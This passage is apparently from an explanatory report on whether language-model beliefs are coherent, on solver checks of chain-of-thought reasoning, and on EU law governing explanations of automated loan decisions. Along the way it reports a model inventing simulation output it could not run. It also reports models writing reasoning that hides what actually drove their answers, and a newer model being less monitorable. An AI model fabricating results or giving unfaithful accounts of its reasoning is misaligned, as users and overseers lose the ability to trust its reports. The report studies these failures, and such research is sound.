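In a harder protein world, no simple formula gives the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly concluded that a simulation was needed, but it could not run one, so it made up the output. When it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and again matched the ideal Bayesian.

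These results are good for anyone who needs correct updates, but they show only that the models can apply Bayes' theorem when the problem states the probabilities. A lender's file doesn't include the probability of each fact given repayment, so the model has to estimate those numbers itself. If the estimates are poor, calculating correctly from them won't fix them.

Training is another way to improve updates. Filbry and colleagues cite a paper in *Nature Communications* in which Qiu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to update as a Bayesian would. This could help show whether models fail because they can't learn the rule or because ordinary training does too little to reinforce it. Betz and Richardson's self-trained models also support the second explanation, though only for synthetic texts.

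Editing a belief from outside has worked less well, as with the model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. In 2024, Hase and colleagues tested such editing on a model they had trained from scratch on partly synthetic text, so they knew how coherent the text was. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Hase's, report in *Are language models rational?* (2024) that existing editing methods left the model's beliefs far from those an ideal Bayesian would hold.

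### Do the norms apply at all?

Hofweber and colleagues call something arational if the norms of rationality don't apply to it. A toaster is arational, so its lack of coherent beliefs doesn't make it irrational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she is subject to those norms and violates them.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that language models with only basic training are arational. An internal state of such a model is defective only if it leads to bad predictions of text, whereas a belief is defective if it is false. This text is full of contradictions, unlike the world people learn from, so a model that learned it well may have to reproduce them. They think that if developers train a model further to be truthful, for example by rewarding answers that human raters judge to be true, its states acquire the function of being true and can count as beliefs.

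If the aim is truth, an argument by the philosopher James Joyce supports coherence. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 both to "Ben will repay" and to "Ben will not repay". One common measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, adds up the squared distances from the truth, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Whatever Ben does, the model scores 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. If it gave both claims 0.5, it would score 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, which is more accurate in either case. Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set that is more accurate whatever the facts turn out to be.

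To apply this to a language model, Hofweber and colleagues have to say what its degrees of belief are. They ask the model whether a claim is true and compare how likely it is to agree or disagree:

degree of belief = P(agree) ÷ (P(agree) + P(disagree)).

If a model has a 0.45 probability of agreeing with a claim, a 0.15 probability of disagreeing, and otherwise avoids the question, its degree of belief in the claim is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. This account excludes norms for updating, on the grounds that present models may not have evidence in the sense that people get it from perception. That seems too strict for a model that reads a loan file, because the file can be evidence even though it may be wrong, just as a letter can be for a loan officer.

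Sceptics deny that there is anything here to assess. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, quote Murray Shanahan's remark that a bare language model doesn't "really" know anything because all it does is predict sequences. They can also point to an example from Hofweber and colleagues, in which someone can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow even though the snow knows nothing about wildlife.

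Herrmann and Levinstein reply that the argument confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans still track the truth in some matters because it helps. A model might likewise track the truth because it helps to predict text. Whether it does is an empirical question, and they propose four standards for an internal state to count as a belief:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right where we would expect the model to know the answer.
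- **Coherence:** it roughly obeys logic and probability, and stays the same when someone rephrases the claim.
- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way across subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it to produce its output.

All four criteria come in degrees, and no single one is enough. Earlier researchers had trained probes that identified true sentences from a model's activations with high accuracy. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. The probes had found something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences. Testing coherence alone can also mislead, because a probe that tracks what most Westerners believe can be nearly as coherent as one that tracks what is true.

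On this view, coherence is part of what makes a state a belief. A model whose answers hardly fit together would have no beliefs to criticise, but a mostly coherent one could have beliefs and occasionally be irrational. This is more convincing than deciding the matter by the type of training, as Hofweber and colleagues do. Raters reward what seems true to them, as Hofweber and colleagues admit, so further training may not give a model's states the function of being true. And if models with only basic training already update more coherently as they get larger, the two types of training differ less sharply than the argument requires.

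The bank is responsible for its decisions even if its network is arational, so it doesn't need to wait for philosophers to agree. It has no excuse for approving Ben when the software's query is whether he will repay and rejecting him when the query is whether he will default.

### What a failed test shows

A system's answers may be incoherent because its beliefs conflict, because it has no beliefs, or because the method used to measure its beliefs is bad. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a coherence test can't distinguish faulty beliefs from inaccurate estimates of them.

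The method of measurement clearly accounts for part of Qwen3.8-27B's apparent incoherence. The model's probabilities for a claim and its negation should add up to 1. On average, its first-word probabilities added up to 0.26 less than that, and its written probabilities to 0.05 more. The two methods can't both faithfully report the same beliefs. The first-word method, which gave the worse result, is close to a shortcut that Hofweber and colleagues suggest for measuring degrees of belief. Anyone who accepts their definition must conclude that Qwen's beliefs were badly incoherent. It seems at least as likely that the definition reflects habits of answering, such as a reluctance to say "yes" to negated questions.

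A different doubt is whether a model's answers must be coherent across separate chats. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* argues that they must, since the questions are still about the same world. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) is more lenient and recommends testing a model within one assigned role, such as weather forecaster, because it is unclear whether answers should agree across roles. Filbry and colleagues suggest that models can apply the rules but lack a lasting representation shared across chats. If so, a model may have no settled belief about a film's rating until someone asks, and may form a new one in each chat.

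A model may also be incoherent because it did well at its original task and faithfully learned contradictory training text. When Hase and colleagues controlled a model's training text, the model's probabilities tracked the amount of incoherence in that text. Hofweber and colleagues think this largely supports the view that rational norms have an effect. But a model that merely copied its text would show the same pattern, so the result fits the sceptics' view just as well.

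An auditor can rule out some of these explanations. She can repeat identical questions to measure random variation, as Li and colleagues did for Jev. She can also reword questions without changing their meaning and compare several ways of reading off the probabilities. If the same conflict appears each time, she can change the internal state that supposedly carries the belief and check the answers to related questions, as researchers did with a belief about the Eiffel Tower.

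Passing a test is ambiguous too. When Gemma 4 31B answers all the questions in one chat and has already given a claim a probability of 0.7, it can subtract this from 1 to give the negation 0.3. It could do so even if it had picked the 0.7 at random. The answers would then be coherent because the earlier answer was in the chat, not because of any belief the model held before it began to write.

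## Can the reasoning a language model writes down be checked by logic?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A chain of thought consists of claims, so checking whether its conclusion follows from its premises doesn't require working out what the model's neurons represent. Once someone has translated the sentences into formulas, a solver can do the check.

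### An argument for Ben's loan

Suppose a language model has Ben's file and the toy lender's rules, and it explains his approval in three sentences.

| Sentence | Formula | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ben has a steady income. | Income(ben) | Ben's file |
| The lender approves every applicant with a steady income and low debt. | ∀x (Income(x) ∧ LowDebt(x) → Approved(x)) | The lender's rules |
| So the lender approves Ben. | Approved(ben) | The first two sentences |

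In the formulas, ∀x means "for every x", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then".

To test the conclusion, the solver looks for a situation in which the first two formulas are true and the third is false. It finds one, called a countermodel, in which Ben has a steady income, high debt and no loan. The lender did approve Ben, because of his address, but a countermodel doesn't have to match what happened. It shows that the two premises in the text don't guarantee the approval.

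The software returns the countermodel to the language model, which can then repair the argument. The quickest repair is to add "Ben has low debt". That makes the argument valid, meaning that it has no countermodel, but the new premise is false. A better repair is to write that Ben lives in district D and that the lender approves every applicant who has a steady income and lives there. Those premises are true, and they show that the address mattered. The solver accepts both repairs because it checks only whether the conclusion follows, so someone still has to compare the premises with Ben's file.

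### Finding a source for every premise

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, automated this procedure. Their program goes through the reasoning sentence by sentence:

1. A language model translates the sentence into a formula. It reuses the names from earlier formulas and adds new ones only if it has to.
2. A solver called Z3 compares the formula with everything the program has accepted so far. If the formula contradicts this, the program records an error. If the formula follows from it, the program accepts the sentence.
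3. If neither is the case, a language model looks for premises that would support the sentence. They can come from the question, a source document or common sense. The solver discards any that contradict the accepted statements.
4. If the sentence still doesn't follow, the program records it as "ungrounded".

Sentences that the program can't translate count as errors too. The model that wrote the reasoning then gets a list of the errors and tries again.

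These checks could accept the false premise "Ben has low debt". The solver compares a new premise only with the statements already accepted, which don't include Ben's high debt unless an earlier sentence mentioned it. An optional step uses another language model to judge whether the source contains each premise.

In an example from Feng and colleagues, Charlie was born in 2005, and the reasoning includes the correct claim that he is at most 18 in 2023. They write that if the claim had been "at most 15", the program would have found a contradiction. But someone aged 14 is both at most 15 and at most 18, so the two claims are compatible and the program would only label the sentence ungrounded. This mistake is easy to make, which is a good reason to leave such questions to a solver.

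They tested the program on reasoning by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The last column below follows from the other figures.

| Test | Correct answers overall | Texts that passed | Correct answers if the text passed | Correct answers if it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (small sets of facts and rules) | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ (biomedical research) | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
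| SARA (tax law) | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

Feng and colleagues' claim that a pass strongly predicts a correct answer holds for the artificial puzzles in ProofWriter, but on the biomedical questions, texts that passed and texts that failed had correct answers about equally often. Most texts failed, usually because a sentence was ungrounded, even though most answers were right.

When the model revised its reasoning after feedback from the solver, the share of texts that passed rose by 8 to 15 percentage points. The share of correct answers changed by less than 2 points, and on ProofWriter it fell. The feedback seems to have helped the model more with writing arguments that pass than with finding the right answer.

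### Checking answers against a policy

Amazon sells a similar check to companies whose chatbots answer questions about rules, such as an airline's refund policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues, first appeared November 2025) describes how it works. Language models translate the policy into formulas once, before any customer asks a question. Experts can then correct the formulas using a structured English version and test cases from a solver.

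When the chatbot gives an answer, several language models translate it independently, and the solver tests whether the translations agree. By default, the service gives a verdict only if all the translations agree. For the original argument about Ben, the verdict would be "satisfiable", meaning the conclusion is compatible with the premises and the policy but doesn't follow from them. The service would also describe one scenario in which Ben gets the loan and one in which he doesn't.

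The paper's example is a park with complicated admission fees. A senior asks whether $35.40 is enough for a visit in the low season, and the chatbot says it isn't. The solver finds a counterexample in which she buys $15 worth of credits for $9 and uses them towards the fee, so the visit costs her about $35.34. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, missed this and accepted the chatbot's answer.

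An and colleagues report a soundness above 99 percent. They define soundness as 1 minus the share of all decisions in which the service wrongly declares an answer valid, so a service that never declared anything valid would score 100 percent. In their test of 1,689 statements, the service made this error 10 times, which gives a soundness of 99.4 percent.

The service declared 179 statements valid, and about 1 in 18 of those was wrong. It recognised only 169 of the 1,131 valid statements, or 15 percent. For comparison, An and colleagues had language models judge the statements directly, without formulas, and required a unanimous verdict from three judges. About 1 in 13 of their approvals was wrong, but they recognised 32 percent of the valid statements. Using logic made an approval somewhat more reliable but rejected many more correct answers. It also produced rules and counterexamples that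 an outsider can check, which a judge's opinion doesn't provide.

The policy contains no facts about individual customers, however. If the chatbot says that Ben has low debt, the claim contradicts his file but not the lender's rules, so the service could declare the answer valid.

### When the formulas misstate the text

A solver's proof is about the formulas, so it is worth little if their meaning differs from the text's. Small translation errors can cause this. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes "like" in one formula and "likes" in another, which the solver treats as unrelated words. The paper also mentions dropping the sign for "every" and inventing a premise.

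People make such mistakes too. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) bases its list of errors partly on a 2008 analysis of 604,000 wrong translations by students, who confused "and" with "if … then" or swapped names. When a model translates several statements together, it can also leave out a premise or write two premises that contradict each other.

In *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026), researchers read 108 translated steps from proofs about computer programs and judged 90 of the translations (83 percent) correct. If every step had this chance of being translated correctly and the errors were independent, only about 16 percent of ten-step arguments would be translated without error. Loan letters might be even harder to translate, because they are further from a formal language than proofs about programs are.

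Reading every formula is slow, so most researchers use automatic measures. According to *Draft-and-Prune* (2026), they usually report how many translations the solver can run and how many of those lead to the right answer. But a wrong translation can also lead to the right answer. Suppose a model translates the lender's rule with "or", so that a steady income or low debt is enough for a loan. Anna has both, so her approval follows from both the correct rule and the wrong one. Under the wrong rule, someone with only low debt would also get a loan, although the lender rejects such applicants. The wrong rule also makes the original argument about Ben valid.

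In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) studied translations that are wrong in this way but still get the expected verdict. They counted a translation as equivalent to its reference if the solver could find no situation in which one was true and the other false. Of the 950 translations in their benchmark, 260 got the expected verdict without being equivalent. They built the benchmark to study this kind of error, so the figure doesn't show how common it is elsewhere.

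They then tested ways of detecting these errors without the reference. The score is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen correct translation above a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. The solver's verdict alone scores 0.5 because it is the same for correct and wrong translations. Checking whether five translations agreed on the verdict scored 0.863. A language model they had trained for the task on examples labelled by a solver scored 0.961.

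The trained model scored between 0.642 and 0.964 on unfamiliar styles of logic problem. The reference isn't always definitive either. Singh and colleagues asked a panel of language models which of a set of disputed translations matched the meaning of the text. Their trained model scored 0.679 at predicting the panel's majority view, while the judge they used for comparison scored 0.778.

Another method uses a round trip to check a translation. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a sentence into a formula, translate the formula back into ordinary language, and turn that into a second formula. If the two formulas are equivalent, they take this as evidence that the translation is right. They applied the method to two Texas legal codes, on transport and on parks and wildlife. When Singh and colleagues tried a round-trip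 check on a different part of their data, it scored only 0.578. One likely reason is that both formulas can contain the same mistake. If the first formula has "or" instead of "and", an accurate translation back will also have "or", and so will the second formula.

*SymDiag* (2026) translates the same reasoning by two independent routes. If the results disagree, the program treats the disagreement as a possible translation error rather than an error in the reasoning. This works better than round-trip translation when the two routes make different mistakes, but both could mistranslate an ambiguous sentence.

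Newer models seem to translate better. In *Sage* (2026), a system for translating mathematics, an older model needed 3.2 rounds of repair on average, while the recent Qwen3.8-27B needed about 1.1 and reached a combined fidelity score of 85.7 percent. In 2.7 percent of cases, the translator solved the problem itself and wrote the answer into the formula. With loans, a translator that is given the decision could similarly add whatever rule makes the decision follow, and the solver would then validate an argument that the original text didn't contain.

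Even a perfect translation can leave readers with a false belief. In *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) point out that people regularly infer more from a sentence than it logically implies. If every applicant from district D repays, then logically some of them do. But someone who reads "some applicants from district D repay" will probably conclude that others don't. Chan and colleagues suggest using language models, which tend to draw the same inferences as people, to look for misleading conclusions after the solver has finished.

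### Did the written reasoning cause the answer?

Suppose a language model now makes the loan decisions itself. It approves Anna and writes that she has a steady income and low debt, and that the bank's policy is to approve such applicants. The premises are true and the conclusion follows, so the argument passes every check so far. But the model may have approved her because of her address, and checking the premises and the logic would not reveal this.

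Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by adding a hint to the question, such as a suggestion that a particular answer is correct. If the model switches to that answer, the hint influenced it, and the reasoning should mention the hint. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models often left the hint out and justified the answer differently. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that even models trained to reason at length mentioned relying on a hint less than 20 percent of the time. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) shows a case where a misleading hint changed the answer while the written reasoning stayed almost the same.

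Other tests change the reasoning or the facts it mentions. Several of the tests below come from a 2023 paper by Lanham and colleagues, which *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) summarises.

| Test | What should happen if the model relies on its reasoning |
|---|---|
| Ask for the answer without any reasoning | The answer may change |
| Replace the reasoning with meaningless symbols | The answer may change |
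| Insert a mistake, or replace a claim with its negation | The answer should change if the claim mattered |
| Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning | The answer should stay the same |
| Change the fact in the question that the reasoning called decisive | The answer should change as the reasoning implies |

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) proposes the negation test, and *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) discusses the test in the last row. To run the negation test on Anna's file, we would change "low debt" to "high debt". If the model still approves her and gives another reason, her low debt wasn't decisive.

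An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model made no use of the original sentence, though. The model may have detected the inserted mistake and ignored it. Or the sentence may have given one of two reasons, each enough to produce the answer on its own.

A changed answer can also mislead. Suppose Anna's address inclines the model to approve her, so it writes about her low debt, and that text leads it to approve her. If we negate the sentence about debt, the answer changes, so the text had an effect. But if she had lived elsewhere, the model would have written about her past default and rejected her, so the address affected the decision by determining which argument the model wrote. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* therefore also requires completeness: the reasoning must include everything in the question that affects the answer. To test for this, an auditor has to guess which unmentioned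 facts to change, such as the address.

Written reasoning sometimes reflects how a model reaches its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were considerably more faithful than models without reasoning training. That study used only one kind of hint, in multiple-choice questions. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 papers which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the task. It also cites 2026 work on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* likewise concludes that the effect of the text depends on the task's difficulty.

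A small network can decide on a loan without writing anything, so a large language model probably doesn't need to reason in writing to decide on one either. Its written reasoning is therefore more likely to be a justification after the fact for a loan decision than for a hard mathematical problem.

Written reasoning may not become more revealing as models improve in other respects. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely released model, states that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

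A bank could pay out a loan only if the solver confirms that an argument for approval follows from verified facts. The argument would then help cause each approval. But the language model would still decide which arguments to submit, and it could search harder for arguments in favor of applicants from district D. Every approval would have a sound argument behind it, but some applicants from elsewhere would miss out on loans even though equally good arguments existed for them.

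### Theorems that a computer has checked

How a model reached its conclusion matters much less in mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it has not released. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Many of the manuscripts come with a version in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

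Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42 percent of the main results have a Lean version. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day later because of a sign error in a proof, and revised 14 others. OpenAI warns that results without a Lean version could contain errors.

Mathematicians can accept a model's Lean proof without trusting the model, as long as they trust Lean's checker and make sure that the formal statement and its definitions express the theorem they had in mind. Matching the statement to the theorem is still a translation problem, but a smaller one than translating written reasoning about a loan. If the statement is right and Lean accepts the proof, the theorem is true, even if its proof steps look nothing like those in the original manuscript.

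For the same reason, a Lean proof isn't a record of how the model found the theorem. The model may have tried many failed approaches first, or started from a guess that it never justified. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, about an earlier release in August, says that OpenAI's staff helped write the Lean versions of an AI system's arguments. For the October manuscripts, OpenAI published abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 groups of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds, citing *Scientific American*, that OpenAI did not publish the prompts.

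None of this makes a theorem less true. But in a loan decision, a checked argument can show that Anna qualifies under the bank's policy, not that the model would have treated her the same way if she lived at another address.

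## What would a reconstruction give the people a decision affects?

Anna got her loan, so she may never ask how the lender would have treated her at another address. Carla has more reason to ask, because the lender turned her down. Her steady income is the only point in her favor, and her score is −0.5.

To contest the refusal, Carla has to know what it was based on. The refusal has one sufficient set, which contains her high debt, her past default and her address outside district D. Those three facts guarantee a refusal even with a steady income. She can check whether each of them is true, and she can object that her address shouldn't count.

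If she would rather get a loan next year, the contrastive sets are more useful. Changing any one of the three facts would have been enough to change the decision. She can pay off her debt or move, but she can't undo the default. The sets don't show which changes are possible or what they cost. If the lender records debt in euros, she also needs to know how far it must fall. Even then, the lender may have retrained its network by the time she has paid.

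To show that it follows the rules, the lender needs a proof about all possible applicants, but the rules are rarely precise enough for that. For example, a solver can't check whether a network is "sufficiently transparent". Bollig (2025), in *A Brief Account of Explainability, Interpretability, and Verifiability in AI*, calls a system verifiable if someone can formally prove that it meets a specification. Companies that follow official technical standards can presume that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but Bollig notes that even these standards rarely contain formal definitions.

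A court hearing a discrimination claim may want proof that a protected feature played no part. For the toy lender, it could compare the eight pairs of applicants who differ only in their address. One pair with different decisions would be enough to refute a claim that the address played no part. In six pairs, both applicants get the same decision. The address changes the decision for applicants with only a steady income, like Carla, and for those with low debt and no past default but no steady income.

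A lender that never asked for applicants' addresses would pass this test, even if it used something closely correlated with address. To find such substitutes, an auditor needs to know which applicants belong to the protected group, and lenders often don't have that data. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, makes such audits somewhat easier. Providers of high-risk AI systems could already process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. The Omnibus extends this permission to the companies that use such systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems.

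### What the GDPR requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has rules for decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) quotes them in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). Article 22 allows such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Only the preamble mentions an explanation of the decision itself, so it was unclear whether anyone had a right to one.

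The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract for 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, although *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR*, a 2025 commentary on the case, notes that her credit score was good. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that anything more was a trade secret. An Austrian court found that this did not let her understand how her score came about.

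The court in Vienna that had to enforce this ruling asked an expert what Dun & Bradstreet should disclose. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, CK's value for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this.

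The CJEU took a different approach in February 2025, summarised in its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. The company also does not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm, according to a passage from the judgment in Bird & Bird's *CJEU decision on algorithmic transparency and secret protection (CJEU C-203/22)*. Lucie's bank, which showed her all of SmartCredit's layers and let her watch her file run through them, would therefore have failed to explain its decision.

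The CJEU suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't set a general rule that excludes access to trade secrets.

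Credit agencies can't avoid these duties by leaving the final refusal to someone else. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), an earlier case about the German agency SCHUFA, the CJEU ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party relies heavily on it. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, discusses what this case law means for companies that score people.

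### Would a reconstruction satisfy the court?

A contrastive set comes closest to what the CJEU suggested, because it lists changes that would have led to another result. The lender could tell Carla that low debt, a clean record or an address in district D would each have got her the loan.

One sufficient set probably gives Anna too little information. {Income, low debt} guarantees her loan, but it leaves out her address, which the lender also used. Even all her sufficient sets together leave out her past default, which lowered her score without changing the outcome. If "which of her data it used" includes data that didn't change the outcome, the lender has to mention the default separately.

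Reason strengths would be less useful. For the toy lender, low debt, no past default and an address in district D all have a strength of 0.5, so telling Carla the strengths would be much like telling CK that her data had equal weighting. The strengths are also the same for every applicant, and they can be high for facts that the lender never used.

It is less clear whether the words "actually applied" require faithfulness. The points lender and the district lender make the same decisions, so they have the same sufficient and contrastive sets, but only the district lender has a separate, stricter standard for people who live elsewhere. On a strict reading, that standard is part of the procedure, and Carla should hear about it. On a looser reading, she only needs to know how changes to her data would affect the decision, and both lenders could send her the same letter. The looser reading is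 much easier to enforce, because anyone with access to the network can test the letter by changing her data and checking the decision.

### When the AI Act's right applies

The AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation, set out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* (as the law stood on July 27, 2026). They can ask for one if a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The company using the system must then explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

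Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right. The GDPR's special rules cover fully automated decisions, so Article 86 matters most when a person makes the final decision with the help of an AI system. If the officer followed the system, a list of the facts that guaranteed its output could serve as the "main elements". But a reconstruction of the network can't explain the system's role in the procedure. The bank has to explain that by describing what its loan officers do with the score and how often they overrule it.

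The right exists in law but has no practical effect yet. The Omnibus kept the general starting date of August 2, 2026, including for Article 86, but postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that those rules start on December 2, 2027 for the group of uses that includes credit assessment. According to the slides of the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), which covered the proposal before its adoption, no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply, so nobody has to give explanations under Article 86 before then.

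Some applicants may have to wait longer. The amended Act covers high-risk systems already in use before the rules start only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Article 86 therefore appears not to apply to a private lender that installs its network in 2027 and leaves the design unchanged. Carla would still have her rights under the GDPR.

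### True explanations that mislead

A lender that wants to keep quiet about district D doesn't need to lie.

| Applicant | What the lender writes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | "Your steady income and low debt guaranteed your loan." | Her income and her address also guaranteed it. |
| Carla | "With low debt, you would have got the loan." | She would also have got it with an address in district D. |

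Both letters are correct, but Anna may conclude that she couldn't have got the loan with higher debt, when her address would have been enough. Carla may spend a year paying off her debt without learning that she could have complained about discrimination.

The lender could do this on a large scale. Six of the eight kinds of applicant it approves have a sufficient set without the address, and all eight kinds it refuses have a contrastive set without it. If the lender sends each refused applicant only one contrastive set, and chooses which one, it never has to mention the district to anyone who might sue.

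Bordt, Finck, Raidl and von Luxburg give a general form of this argument in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022). They consider explanations that a company produces after a decision, when its interests conflict with those of the person receiving them. The company wants an accurate classifier and explanations that nobody can contest. Because no explanation is uniquely correct, the company can find one that suits it without having to tailor its classifier to a particular explanation method.

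One response is to make the lender disclose all the sufficient sets. The network and the list of possible inputs determine these sets mathematically, so the lender can't pick among them. For Anna, all the sets fit on one line.

Other lenders' decisions could require much longer explanations. Suppose a lender gives one point for each of 20 facts and approves everyone with at least ten points. For an applicant with all 20, any ten facts form a sufficient set, which makes 184,756 sets, far too many for a concise explanation. "At least ten of these 20 points" explains the same decision in a few words, but a trained network may have no such summary. The lender can also still influence which inputs count as possible. As with the postcode, excluding certain combinations can remove a protected feature from every set.

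A second reply is to let the other side choose the question. Carla's lawyer could ask whether the lender would have approved her in district D, and one run of the network would give the answer. This seems the better remedy, because it takes little computation and the lender can't predict every question. It requires access to the network and some assurance that the network in court is the one that made the decision. The list of past scores that the Austrian expert wanted could help provide that assurance, but it would have to go through a court or authority if it contained other people's data.

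Authorities already have some of the necessary powers. Data protection authorities can demand all the information they need from a company. Under the Omnibus, authorities that enforce the right to non-discrimination can also go through the agencies that supervise the market to get documentation that companies keep under the AI Act. But officials still have to know which questions to ask, and a discriminatory pattern that nobody thinks to test for will stay hidden.

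Neither reply addresses another objection from Bordt and colleagues, that an algorithm has a coarse and incomplete view of the world. Carla may have defaulted because she was in hospital. The lender's file records her default only as a 0 for "no past default", so no explanation made from the file can mention her illness. She would have to tell the person who reviews her case under Article 22.

### Would applicants understand it?

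According to the CJEU, an explanation must enable people to understand and challenge the decision. A proof that a set of input features is sufficient for the decision can't show that people can do either. Bassan et al. and Boumazouza et al. measured the size of their explanations, but a short explanation can still confuse its reader.

Researchers could show people Anna's letter and ask whether a neighbour with a steady income and high debt would get a loan. The letter doesn't settle this, so the right answer is "I can't tell". Many readers might say no, because people often take "if" to mean "only if", much as they take "some" to mean "not all" in the example by Chan and colleagues. Researchers could also plant a mistake or an unlawful ground in applicants' files and compare how often applicants find it with different kinds of explanation. Without such comparisons, lenders and courts have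 to guess which format helps.

### A higher standard than for people?

A loan officer can't list the sufficient sets for her decisions either. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people may expect more transparency from algorithms than human decision-makers can offer. European law treats the two differently. Carla would have no right under Article 15 to learn the logic involved if an officer had refused her without any automated scoring.

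There are good reasons to test a network more strictly than a loan officer. An auditor can rerun the network on Carla's file with only the address changed, but she can't make an officer forget the file and decide again. A lender may also use one network for all its customers, so a hidden bias toward district D affects them all, whereas a hundred officers would have different prejudices.

These reasons don't support asking for a more detailed explanation. The CJEU asks companies to explain which data they used and how the data affected the decision, which is roughly what a conscientious officer would tell a customer. The double standard is therefore easier to defend for audits than for letters to applicants.

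### Giving and asking for reasons

If Carla explains that she was in hospital, an officer can also ask for proof, change the decision or say why the illness makes no difference, whereas the toy lender can only return −0.5 again.

Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, argues that some AI systems could take part in such an exchange. He draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who explains the meaning of a claim by its role in inference, that is, by what supports it and what follows from it. Marchettoni judges a system by whether it can back up its claims with reasons and ask others for theirs. In his view, the great complexity of a deep network doesn't rule this out. He thinks this reopens the debate about whether algorithms need to be transparent.

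A language model that handles loan applications could discuss Carla's illness with her. It might argue well and still have refused her because of her address, since the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that caused its decision. If the criterion concerns only what a system can do in conversation, a system can meet it without its decisions being transparent.

Giving a reason also commits the speaker to what follows from it. If Anna is told that a steady income and low debt are enough, the model should approve the next applicant who has both. Filbry and colleagues found that models often give contradictory answers to related questions in separate chats, so a model can't be relied on to apply a stated reason consistently from one customer to the next.

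A sufficient set of facts can help here because every applicant who has those facts should get the same decision. If a bank gives such a set as its reason for approving someone, a court can look for another applicant who had the same facts and was refused. Finding one would show that the reason was false or that the bank has changed its rule. A court can hold the bank to its reason in this way whether or not the bank's model counts as a participant in the exchange.

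### Knowing why and being justified

Suppose Lucie's bank finally explains her score truthfully and completely, telling her that she would have got the mortgage if she hadn't followed those fans of French film on Twitter. She now knows which data SmartCredit used and what difference they made, which is probably all that the GDPR entitles her to. This is useful because people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court, as the Austrian social ministry points out in its *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025).

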